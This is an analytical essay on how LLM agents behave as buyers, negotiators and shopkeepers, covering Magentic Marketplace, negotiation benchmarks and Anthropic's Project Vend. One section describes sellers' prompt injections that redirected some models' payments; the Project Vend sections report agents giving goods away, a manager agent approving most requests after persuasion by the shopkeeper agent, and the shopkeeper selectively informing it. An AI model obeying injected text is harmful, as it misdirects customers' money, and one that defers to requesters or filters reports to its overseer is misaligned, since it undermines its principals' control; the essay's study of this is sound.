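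In a talk about the project, Bansal reported that agents "never even looked at the alternatives". The paper similarly says that the models that always took the first proposal never waited to compare once they had an offer. This is expected in a market where a single fetched message is enough to trigger a payment. But GPT-4.1 must have read later proposals at least sometimes, because it bought from them in up to 40% of its contractor purchases.

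So the shares mostly measure how often an assistant paid before it had anything to compare. They are weak evidence of how it would choose between a first offer and a better one it had read.

Results from the full market suggest that some of the same models could compare offers well. In one condition, each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, so it did not have to search. Bansal and colleagues report that several models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible total utility. They also did better than a rule that picked at random among the businesses meeting every requirement.

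An assistant that paid the first suitable business to reply, whatever its price, should do only about as well as that random rule, unless cheap businesses tend to reply faster. Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably compared prices in some way, although it took the first proposal in 93% of purchases in the other test. It could have asked several restaurants for their prices in ordinary messages and requested a formal proposal only from the cheapest, so that the first proposal came from the restaurant it had already chosen. Or it may have waited when the offers differed and paid at once when they looked alike. In either case, the 93% figure alone is a poor guide to how much money customers lost.

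### Satisficing or inertia?

Bansal and colleagues interpret the result as satisficing. They also call it "severe anchoring", but anchoring would require the first price to influence how the assistants judged later ones, and most of them seem to have paid without reading any later price.

Satisficing explains the behaviour better than status quo bias does. The status quo here is no meal and no payment, and a positive switching threshold in the acceptance formula makes an assistant less likely to pay $24. Paying immediately is therefore, if anything, evidence against status quo bias. The assistants may still have been attached to the first proposal, but only an assistant that had read a second one could have shown this.

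Stopping early can also be sensible. Microsoft's formula leaves out the customer's time and the cost of running the model for longer. If another round of waiting cost $3 and gained $2 on average, the assistant should pay at once. Waiting may well cost more than it gains for a $20 lunch, but probably not for a new kitchen, where quotes can differ by thousands of dollars.

Satisficing requires a standard, though, and the experiment doesn't show that the assistants had one. A satisficing assistant would reject a first proposal that lacked live music or cost far too much, but one that was eager to trade, or that treated every proposal as a request to be granted, might accept it. Researchers could test for a standard by raising the price of the first proposal in steps, from the $20 average to above the $40 the order is worth. An assistant with a sensible standard should stop accepting somewhere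 below $40, while a deferential one might keep accepting at a loss.

A different control is needed to distinguish haste from attachment. The market could hold the proposals until all three were ready, then deliver them together in random order. All three should meet the customer's request and differ slightly in price, for example $18, $19 and $20. If the assistants then chose the $18 proposal regardless of its position, the original result was a failure to wait. If they kept choosing the proposal at the top, they had a bias towards the first item in a list, like most of the models in *Advertising to Agents*.

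A second group of assistants would receive one proposal early, chosen at random, and would have to read the other two before they could pay. If the assistants were attached to the standing offer, the two groups would choose differently. Suppose the $19 proposal is chosen 10% of the time when it is listed first in a batch, but 40% of the time when it arrives alone, before the $18 proposal. Both groups would have read the same three offers in the same order, so the extra 30 points would have to come from the first offer's earlier arrival. Forced waiting is also a possible remedy, but here it only ensures that the assistants have a choice.

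### More search results, worse purchases

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, total utility fell for all five models they tested. The drop was 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what the model could do. A longer list should not harm even an assistant that compares carelessly, since it can ignore the extra entries.

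The announcement's chart shows that the 100 customers' total gain with Sonnet 4 fell from about $1,800 to $600, out of a best possible total of about $2,200. The average customer's gain thus fell from about $18 to $6.

The totals don't distinguish between two nearly opposite faults: buying nothing, which would look like paralysis, and buying the wrong thing, which would look like carelessness. Suppose every customer starts with a good purchase that costs $20 and leaves them $20 better off after paying. Compared with that, a customer whose assistant buys nothing is $20 worse off, and one whose assistant spends $20 on a meal that doesn't fit is $40 worse off. A 65% drop could therefore mean that about two thirds of customers got nothing or that about one third got the wrong thing.

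How the assistants handled the longer lists may help explain their losses. Sonnet 4 sent only about 10 to 15 messages per customer regardless of how many results it had, and often wrote to businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent even fewer messages but lost little, apparently because they guessed better about which businesses to contact. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every business on the list, sending over 100 messages per customer, but its total still fell from about $1,700 to $1,350.

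In his talk, Bansal attributed the decline to agents exploring too little, but Gemini's result shows that this can't be the whole explanation. The paper proposes another, which is that agents do worse because they tend to pay early. With 300 businesses for 100 customers, the software built about three businesses around each order. If a good search returns only those three, the first reply is likely to come from a reasonable match, but if the assistant writes to dozens of businesses, it may well come from a poor one. The extra conversations also give the model more text to work through, which can make a mistake more likely.

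This explanation would make first-proposal bias more costly in a large market than in a small one, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. To test it, researchers would have to give an assistant 100 results and make it wait for the replies before paying. If most of the loss then disappeared, early payment was the cause. If the loss remained, the assistant more likely chose poorly whom to contact or was confused by too much text.

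### What sellers write about themselves

Sellers write the descriptions that appear in search results, and Bansal and colleagues tested whether dishonest descriptions attracted more business. Some contained invented awards and certificates. Others contained false reviews and claims of popularity, or warnings of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The most aggressive used prompt injection, which is hidden text written to look like an instruction to the agent, such as to choose this restaurant regardless of anything else. A stronger version added a fake emergency and claims that competitors had committed crimes.

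Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, but the strongest injection diverted some of Gemini's restaurant orders, leaving the honest restaurants with an average of 1.6 payments out of 3. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and injected instructions often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business. Invented awards and reviews also won extra orders from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

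The utility formula doesn't count awards or popularity, so they can raise an assistant's estimate of what a meal is worth without changing what the customer gets. An agent that obeys an injected instruction, by contrast, no longer needs to compare the offers. Neither effect has much to do with a preference for the status quo, but both make the agent exploitable through wording. The payments that a dishonest restaurant attracts don't measure the customer's loss, because the customer loses nothing when an order moves between two equally suitable restaurants with the same prices.

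*Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of product recommendations, comes closer to a dollar figure. Moderately worded claims of authority shifted the models' recommendations in 73.3% of trials, and claims of popularity did so in 50.7%. Appeals to scarcity or fear of loss did so in fewer than 12%. A claim of authority had the same effect as a 15.3% price cut, or about $3 on a $20 order.

Susceptibility also varied widely between models there. The estimated rate for authority claims was at least 97.5% for Gemini, while Claude's margin of error ran from 24.4% to 85%.

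Empty praise can sway an agent even when the agent has facts it can check. In *Advertising to Agents*, a verifiable specification in a tool's listing influenced agents' choices no more than a phrase such as "world-class". Agents more often picked tools that could not do the job when praise appeared next to a numerical limit written in prose. In Magentic Marketplace, such a choice would be a purchase with a fit of 0. A warning in the agent's instructions changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

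### Newer models and a possible fix

GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the Magentic Marketplace experiments, in September 2025. Several generations of models have followed. In May 2026 the same Microsoft group published *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash alongside the older GPT-4.1. It did not repeat the first-proposal test. Each buying agent faced a single seller for up to ten rounds, so it had no other offers to wait for, but it could still accept or haggle.

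The seller always opened above the buyer's reservation price, so accepting the first proposal meant a loss for the buyer. Microsoft scored buyers on their share of the surplus and on how carefully they negotiated, including whether they gathered information and made counteroffers before giving way. GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95% of its negotiations. The three newer models negotiated carefully in roughly 90% of theirs but still got a poor price. Instructions to push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's share of the surplus by 12 percentage points but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

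Newer models thus seem less likely to accept an offer without pushing back, at least when the opening price is clearly too high. This doesn't show that they would also wait for a second restaurant to reply, since a decent first proposal gives them less reason to hesitate.

Training may help with that. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained an agent that could sell one item to any of three buyers, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, only slightly above the others. It sold to that buyer for $19, $0.25 above cost, and never approached the other two, one of whom could have paid $40.11.

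Unlike an agent that pays before the other offers arrive, this agent had seen all three opening bids. Its mistake was to treat a small difference between them as a sign of who would pay most. After training, the agent used its first three turns to quote each buyer the list price of $34.99. It then refused lower bids, even profitable ones, until one buyer reached $32.50. By the paper's measure, it obtained 84.7% of the available surplus, up from 1.5% before training.

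These figures come from illustrative negotiations, so they do not show how often the trained agent does this well. Holding out worked because one buyer had a large budget. If no buyer could have paid more than $25, an agent that kept refusing profitable bids would have made no sale.

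## Opening prices and concessions in negotiation games

The assistants in Magentic Marketplace usually bought from the first seller to make a proposal, often without seeing another proposal. In a negotiation game, two agents usually haggle, exchanging offers until one accepts or they run out of rounds. Games with a high opening price still tend to end with a high final price. Researchers commonly call this anchoring, but the opening price can also affect the final one because the agents make their concessions from it, and because it may reveal what the agent that proposed it needs.

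### Splitting the difference

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models play bargaining games. GPT-4 played both the buyer and the seller of an item in 100 games. For each game, the software randomly drew the seller's cost between 20 and 40 and the item's value to the buyer between 60 and 80. Neither agent knew the other's figure. The seller named a price first, and the two then took turns.

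Higher opening prices tended to go with higher final prices, with a rank correlation of 0.716. Bianchi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring. They also found that both agents tended to split the difference, as people often do when they haggle. Each new offer tracked the average of the two sides' latest offers.

Splitting the difference is enough to make the final price rise with the opening price. Suppose the seller of the lamp, which costs the seller $30 and is worth $70 to the buyer, opens at $80. The buyer answers $40, the seller proposes the average, $60, and the buyer accepts. If the seller had opened at $100 and the buyer had still answered $40, they would have met at $70, leaving the buyer no surplus. The extra $20 on the opening price adds $10 to the final price, although the buyer's estimate of the lamp's value has not changed. An opening price of $110 would lead to a price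 of $75, and the buyer would lose $5 unless its agent checked the price against its reservation price before agreeing.

If neither side accepts and both keep averaging, the offers after $80 and $40 are $60, $50, $55 and $52.50, and they close in on $53.33. For any two openings, the offers approach

final price = (first offer + 2 × second offer) / 3

The agent that answers therefore has twice as much influence as the agent that opens. This may partly explain why NegotiationArena's sellers, which always opened, did rather badly. In a separate set of games, where the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 paid only 41 on average as a buyer.

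An agent that splits the difference is easy to exploit if the other side doesn't do the same. If the lamp's seller stays at $80 while the buyer keeps averaging, the buyer's offers go from $40 to $60, $70 and $75. An apartment negotiation in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) was somewhat similar. The seller's agent asked for $2,850 and the buyer's agent offered $1,530. The seller came down by $100, to $2,750. The buyer then went up by $570, to $2,100, close to the $2,140 midpoint between its first offer and the seller's new price. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often agents concede so unequally.

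Splitting the difference can also lead a buyer to offer more than the seller's opening price, even though it should accept that price or offer less. When Bianchi and colleagues gave the buyer a valuation about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 offered more than the seller had asked for in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for a buyer with an ordinary valuation. Prompting GPT-4 to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treats negotiation as meeting in the middle. If so, a buyer that values an item at $300 would respond to an asking price of $50 by raising its offer towards $175, the midpoint.

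Anchoring does not explain why GPT-4, as the buyer, offered more than the asking price, because an agent drawn to that price has no reason to exceed it. Attachment to the status quo does not explain it either, because that would make the buyer more reluctant to spend its money. GPT-4 seems to have followed a haggling routine without checking whether the next step would gain it anything.

### How much of the opening price survives

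A correlation shows that two prices move together, but not by how many dollars. To measure that, researchers need to change only the opening price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) does this in AgoraBench, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of market. In the simplest market, a seller's agent offered a camera at either $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer's agent made the first offer. AgoraBench always sets the seller's opening price above the most the buyer will pay, so a buyer that follows its instructions has to haggle. The table gives the average price each buyer paid.

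| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the opening price was $30 lower, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $12.50 less (42% of the cut) and Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $14.80 less (49%). Both savings are close to the 50% expected if the two sides simply split the difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid only $5.40 less. Making the first offer saved Gemini 1.5 Pro a further $9.50 and Gemini 1.0 Pro a further $20.70, but Flash paid $9.60 more when it made the first offer.

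Oh and colleagues ran ten negotiations for each model and setting, so these percentages are rough and Flash's differences could easily be due to chance. The models are also several generations old.

Results in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) suggest a similar fraction. The paper compares ways of having a model think before it replies. In a bargaining task, one method led agents to open lower than ordinary thinking did, by 3.74 percentage points of the list price. The price then rose by 1.78 points more during the negotiation, but the agreed price was still 1.95 points lower, about half of the difference in opening offers. This evidence is weaker than AgoraBench's because the method may also have changed how the agents haggled after their opening offers.

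*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, a 2026 bargaining experiment, found that when people made more aggressive first offers, disagreement became more likely, but they got a better share if the two sides did agree. An extreme opening price is much less risky against an agent that always meets the other side halfway.

However, ignoring the other side's price altogether can lead to fewer deals. Oh and colleagues also tested buyers whose offers rose steadily from 50% to 100% of their budget, whatever the seller asked for. Against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller in single-product markets, these buyers reached a deal only 36% of the time, compared with 96% when the same models chose their own offers. The seller often walked away early.

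Some agents don't move their offers in a consistent direction. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and closed the deal. They saw such reversals mostly in smaller models. The buyer clearly wasn't sticking to its earlier offer or splitting the difference. The reversal may have been a tactic or just random variation in its choices, but the buyer's first offer had already revealed that it would pay $480.

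### When the opening price reveals something

An agent usually chooses its own opening offer, and whatever leads it to open high may also lead it to settle high. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people opened near the middle of the range that both sides could accept and settled there, at about $230,000. Language-model buyers all opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and those using GPT-4.1-nano settled at about $228,500. The lower openings could have produced the lower price, but some of the model sellers had also revealed their lowest acceptable price early on, against their instructions. Doing so invites a low opening offer and weakens the seller's position for the rest of the negotiation, so it could lower the final price even if opening offers had no influence.

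*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each playing against a copy of itself. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent had to agree on the order size and the total price. Each unit cost the seller $30, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, and the seller considered each equally likely. The buyer opened in 1,080 negotiations and the seller in another 1,080.

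When the buyer opened, the correlation between the opening quantity and the final quantity was 0.911. The buyer's demand affected both quantities, so this correlation doesn't by itself show strong anchoring. Buyers with high demand opened at 77.8 units on average, and buyers with low demand opened at 41.6.

These openings were also close to the best possible orders. An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering if it has at least an even chance of selling. Demand is as likely to be above its average as below it, so the two sides maximize their expected joint profit by ordering the average, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The agents therefore had little reason to move away from an opening of 77.8 or 41.6.

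Differences in demand inflate the correlation between opening and final quantities, as a hypothetical example with four buyers shows. One low-demand buyer opens at 40 and ends with 43, and the other opens at 44 and ends with 41. One high-demand buyer opens at 76 and ends with 79, and the other opens at 80 and ends with 77. In each pair, the buyer that opened higher ended with less, yet the correlation across all four is 0.99.

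A difference like the one in demand, which affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, is called a confounder. The simplest way to deal with it is to compare only buyers with the same level of demand. Liang and Xu report the correlations both ways:

| Who opens | Buyers included | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High demand | 0.349 | 0.687 |
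| Buyer | Low demand | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | All | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High demand | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low demand | 0.269 | 0.478 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. When the buyer opens, this share is 83% across all buyers, but only about 12% among those with high demand and 10% among those with low demand. Most of the apparent anchoring of quantities therefore comes from the difference between high-demand and low-demand buyers. The correlations within each group are also imprecise measures of an opening offer's influence, because buyers with the same demand presumably open with fairly similar quantities, and a narrow range of openings tends to lower a correlation.

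When the seller opens, pooling the two kinds of buyer instead lowers the correlation to 0.164, below that for either kind alone. The seller doesn't know the buyer's demand and proposes 60.5 units on average, about halfway between 40 and 80. The quantity then rises for one kind of buyer and falls for the other, which hides much of the relationship in the pooled data.

The payment correlations are still confounded by the rates of delay and the choice of model, although they remain fairly high after the split by demand, which seems to support anchoring better. Liang and Xu told the agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink with every round of delay, and used four combinations of these rates. A buyer whose profit shrinks quickly has reason both to offer more at the start and to pay more in the end. The buyer's average share of the surplus also varied by model, from 38% when GPT-5.2 played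 itself to 91% when Qwen3-Max did. Isolating the effect of the opening payment would require comparing negotiations with the same model and the same rates of delay.

Buyers received almost the same share of the surplus whether they made the first offer (54.1%) or the seller did (52.8%). This is what we would expect if both sides' opening offers influenced the final price about equally, as they do when agents settle halfway between them. If the first offer had mattered more, the side that made it should have done clearly better.

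The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than bargaining theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but the agents gave the buyer 40%. When the seller was less patient, the predicted share for the buyer was about 91%, and the agents gave the buyer 71%. A tendency to settle near an even split would produce both deviations.

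### Newer models and a misleading correlation

The original NegotiationArena result has the same weakness. A seller with a high cost is likely to set a high opening price and to refuse low offers, so the cost may explain some of the 0.716 correlation.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again over 100 games in which a model played itself. Before computing the correlation, the researchers rescaled each price so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's value. The correlation was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, both higher than GPT-4's. They conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring.

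Rescaling adjusts for differences in cost and value, but it can also make opening and final prices correlate even when the opening price has no influence on the final price. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every game ends at 45. The opening price never varies, so it cannot explain any difference between games. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the rescaled opening and final prices are 0.75 and 0.625. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. The rescaled prices rise and fall together because both are calculated from the same cost and value.

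The actual results were close to this example. Ríos and colleagues found that sellers with very different costs often opened at the same round numbers, especially 50. They describe this as a second kind of anchoring, in which the model picks a familiar number instead of working out a price from its cost. This pattern also means the correlations of 0.78 and 0.91 probably overstate how much the opening price influenced the final one.

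Many of the games in their chart ended close to the seller's opening price, so the buyers got only small reductions. This evidence is simpler, and rescaling cannot distort it. But the small reductions may not have cost the buyers much. With an average cost of 30 and an average value of 70, a price of 50 splits the surplus evenly, so a buyer has little reason to push for less. Researchers would have to make the sellers open at 65 or 75 to see whether buyers also give in to bad opening prices.

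Ríos and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased Claude's correlation from 0.71 to 0.90 and barely changed Gemini's. The pattern therefore appears at more than one temperature, though the doubts about rescaling apply at every temperature.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation benchmark, handles the problem better. Its software plays the counterparty and randomly chooses how harsh the first offer is relative to the counterparty's reservation price. Two sellers with the same cost may therefore open at very different prices, so an agent can't infer the cost from the opening price. If the final price still varies with the random part of the opening price, differences in cost can't explain it.

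### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent might rely on the opening price because it has little else to go on. If so, telling it what the other side wants should help. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with negotiations over a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, model, interior, warranty and trade-in value. The researchers randomly set how important each term was to each agent. They gave neither agent, one agent or both a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

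The agents, which used Qwen3-235B, took in the information. By the middle of a negotiation, when informed agents named the other side's priorities in their reasoning, they were right roughly 70% of the time or more. But the information didn't reliably help the agent that had it. Cosentino and colleagues scored each outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible). When only the seller was informed, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

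The informed sellers used what they knew to please the buyer. Sellers in general also made concessions without charging for them. When a seller gave up the car model or interior it preferred, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. Requiring both agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return did not make the deals more efficient, and it raised the failure rate of informed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

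In the 123 deals for a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price proposed and only weakly related to how much either agent cared about price. This answers part of the objection to the supply-chain study. If caring more about price had led agents to both open and settle at different prices, how much they cared should also have predicted the final price.

The game left the price unusually open, however. The buyer could pay $20,000 to $45,000 and the seller could accept $25,000 to $55,000, so both could agree to any price from $25,000 to $45,000. With nine other terms to discuss, the agents could easily use the first price offered in that range as a starting point. The instructions also included an example of a buyer looking for a truck at around $35,000, the middle of the range. Some agents may have taken their first price from this example, in which case the anchor would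 have come from the prompt, before either side made an offer.

### Is anchoring a form of inertia?

The status quo in these games is having no deal, not the opening price, because an agent that does nothing ends up without a deal. The agents do not seem attached to that status quo. A positive switching threshold should make many negotiations fail, but Liang and Xu's agents agreed in 98.9% of theirs. They did not stick to the opening offer either. When both sides were equally patient, only 8.5% of the negotiations ended in the first round. The opening offer could still affect the final terms, because the agents moved away from it gradually, in steps whose size depended on where they had started.

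The opposite view is also reasonable. Once an offer has been made, an agent may treat it as the default and require a justification for changing it but not for accepting it.

In the car negotiations, the opening offer could become the default. The researchers asked the agents for short replies that named only the terms they wanted to change, and the software filled in the rest from the other side's previous offer. A buyer that asked only for a better trade-in value therefore kept the price from the seller's previous offer. The final price may have followed the opening price partly because neither agent mentioned price again.

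The paper on goal pursuit describes a similar effect in a task where agents discussed a charitable donation. Each conversation ended at the first valid decision to donate, so a small sum meant as a starting point could become the final donation.

In both cases, the earlier figure is part of the status quo in the strict sense, since it takes effect if the agents leave it alone. But the results don't show that the agents preferred to leave it alone. An agent with ten terms to settle may have left the price alone through inattention. Cosentino and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat with a rule that every offer must restate all ten terms. If the link between first and final price became much weaker, the automatic filling-in caused most of the original link.

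Defaults cannot explain the AgoraBench results in the same way. The buyer and seller negotiated only the price of the camera. The seller opened at $550 or $520, and the buyer was not allowed to pay that much, so neither opening price could stand as the final price in a permitted deal. The choice of opening price still changed the final price, which shows that an opening price can have an effect without being a default.

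A single experiment could separate the explanations. Suppose several agents each negotiate for the $70 lamp on a buyer's behalf, and researchers show each agent either 45 or 65, chosen at random. For some agents, the number is the lamp's catalogue number. For others, it is the seller's opening price, which lapses unless the agent accepts it. For the rest, it is the price at which the sale will go through unless the agent objects. Every agent knows the seller's cost, so none can learn anything about it from the number.

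An agent prone to psychological anchoring should pay more after seeing 65, even when it is only a catalogue number. An agent that splits the difference should ignore the catalogue number but respond to both kinds of price. An agent attached to defaults should respond most to the number when the sale goes through automatically unless it objects, and it should object less often than its gain from haggling would justify.

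## Shopkeepers talked into discounts: Project Vend

Unlike the agents in a negotiation game, an agent running a shop doesn't have to bargain. It can post prices, which stand until it changes them. In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude almost never raised a price on its own initiative, but it repeatedly gave discounts to customers who asked for them.

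### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Under its instructions, it owned the business, had to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

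Claudius could search the web, email wholesalers, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on the company's Slack. The email tool was simulated, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without revealing this to Claudius. Claudius could also keep notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recall in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, that they built the first version in about three days. They reused most of the code from Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business. They had expected Claudius to study which snacks sold well and adjust its stock, but employees used Slack to order unusual things. One jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, and orders for other metal objects followed.

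### What Claudius gave away and what it turned down

Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes. Others then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

A discount that leaves the price above cost is only an inferior deal, but a 25% discount turns a sale into a losing deal if the shop has marked the item up by less than a third. Claudius offered that discount to Anthropic employees. As one of them pointed out, they made up about 99% of its customers, so the discount was in effect a general price cut.

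Claudius lost the most money on metal cubes. It quoted prices for them without looking up what they cost, and some of those prices were below cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid.

Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius could have made $85, but it replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. It raised a price in response to high demand just once, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95.

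Claudius also charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It did not change the price when a customer pointed this out.

The employee who questioned the staff discount briefly had more success. Claudius praised the point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

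### One threshold cannot explain both mistakes

Claudius left the Coke Zero at $3.00 and rarely raised a price. If the posted price is the status quo, this looks like status quo bias, but only when nobody asked for a change. Claudius granted discounts freely when customers asked, though the same bias should have made it refuse them.

If Claudius judged its gains correctly and had little choice noise, no single switching threshold in the acceptance formula explains why it both turned down an $85 gain on the Irn-Bru and gave away a bag of chips. The first choice requires a threshold above $85, and the second, a sure loss, requires one below zero.

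An extremely noisy agent might make both. The noisy agent in the earlier example, with no threshold and a sensitivity of 0.1, would turn down an $85 gain about once in 4,900 offers. For it to turn down that gain once in ten offers, its sensitivity would have to fall to 0.026. It would then also refuse about half of all requests for a small discount, which doesn't seem to match Claudius's behavior.

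Misjudged value is a more plausible explanation. If Claudius hadn't checked what a cube cost, it could not tell that a quote was too low, and it may not have looked up the cost of Irn-Bru either. It may also have misread the offer as a suggestion about what to stock. Petersson says he and Backlund wanted the agent to behave like an entrepreneur who, when one person requests a product, waits to see whether perhaps five others want it too. Claudius's reply fits that policy, but an offer of $100 for $15 worth of drinks justified placing the order even for one customer.

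Misjudged value cannot explain why the agent gave goods away, though, because an agent needs no cost data to know that a tungsten cube is worth more than nothing. The customer's request matters more in these cases.

### Better records and required price checks

A second report, also titled *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), appeared that December and covers the second phase. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could also compare suppliers in a web browser and send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything.

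Anthropic also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among its most effective changes, and required procedures may help other trading agents too.

As the second phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. By then the business had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. It still could not reliably make a profit, even on its most popular items.

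Some of the improvement came from changes to the merchandise rather than from how Claudius handled customers. Anthropic added a second agent, Clothius, to design and sell custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on them itself. The published profits combine all the locations, so a better range of products could have raised them even if Claudius conceded as much to customers as before.

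### A manager who approved the exceptions

Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Petersson says they strongly prompted Seymour to put profit first, because Claudius was not doing so. Seymour set sales targets, required Claudius to get approval for every financial decision and banned prices that left a margin below 50%.

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The shop gives up only part of the revenue from a sale when it offers a discount, but all of it when it issues a refund or a credit, so it could have granted fewer concessions and still lost more money.

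Anthropic doesn't report what each kind of concession cost. The dollar figures below are invented to show how the changes could add up.

| Concession | Reported change in number | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | $100 | $20 |
| Free items | Down by half | $50 | $25 |
| Refunds | Tripled | $50 | $150 |
| Store credits | Doubled | $50 | $100 |
| Total | | $250 | $295 |

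In this example the manager makes things worse. If discounts had cost $200 at the start instead of $100, the total would have fallen from $350 to $315. Anthropic suspects the business may have started to make money despite its manager.

Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the requests. If most of these concessions lost money, noise alone cannot explain the approvals, because even a very noisy agent with no threshold accepts a loss less than half the time. The approval rate would then require a negative threshold, a mistaken belief that leniency is profitable, or deference to whoever is asking.

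Some of the approvals may have been good business. A customer whose order never arrived is owed a refund, and a small credit can keep a regular customer. Claudius also chose which cases to send to Seymour and may have sent mostly the deserving ones. But by Backlund's account, Seymour would begin as a tough manager, Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. Their views converged as they talked.

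Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. Petersson guesses that long conversations make this worse, because the agents' own messages crowd out information about the business and both drift back towards being the helpful assistant they were trained to be. Some of their overnight conversations ended in messages about "eternal transcendence", which used computing time but lost the shop no other money.

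A manager that sees only the shopkeeper's summary of a case is also poorly placed to refuse, because the summary comes from an agent that the customer has already persuaded. Seymour could have checked each request against the sales records, but an agent seeking approval has little reason to supply figures that count against it.

### Onions and gold

A product engineer at Anthropic asked whether Claudius would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour worked out a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the two sides would settle any difference from the contract price. If onions cost $0.80 a pound by then, the shop would pay the engineer $60, and if they cost $0.50, the engineer would pay the shop $60.

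Seymour had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 and set the contract price in the middle of that range. By that estimate, the shop would break even on average, and it charged no fee for taking the risk. It also did not ask why the engineer wanted the contract. Someone who offers to fix a price may well expect it to rise, which would make an apparently even bet a losing one for the shop.

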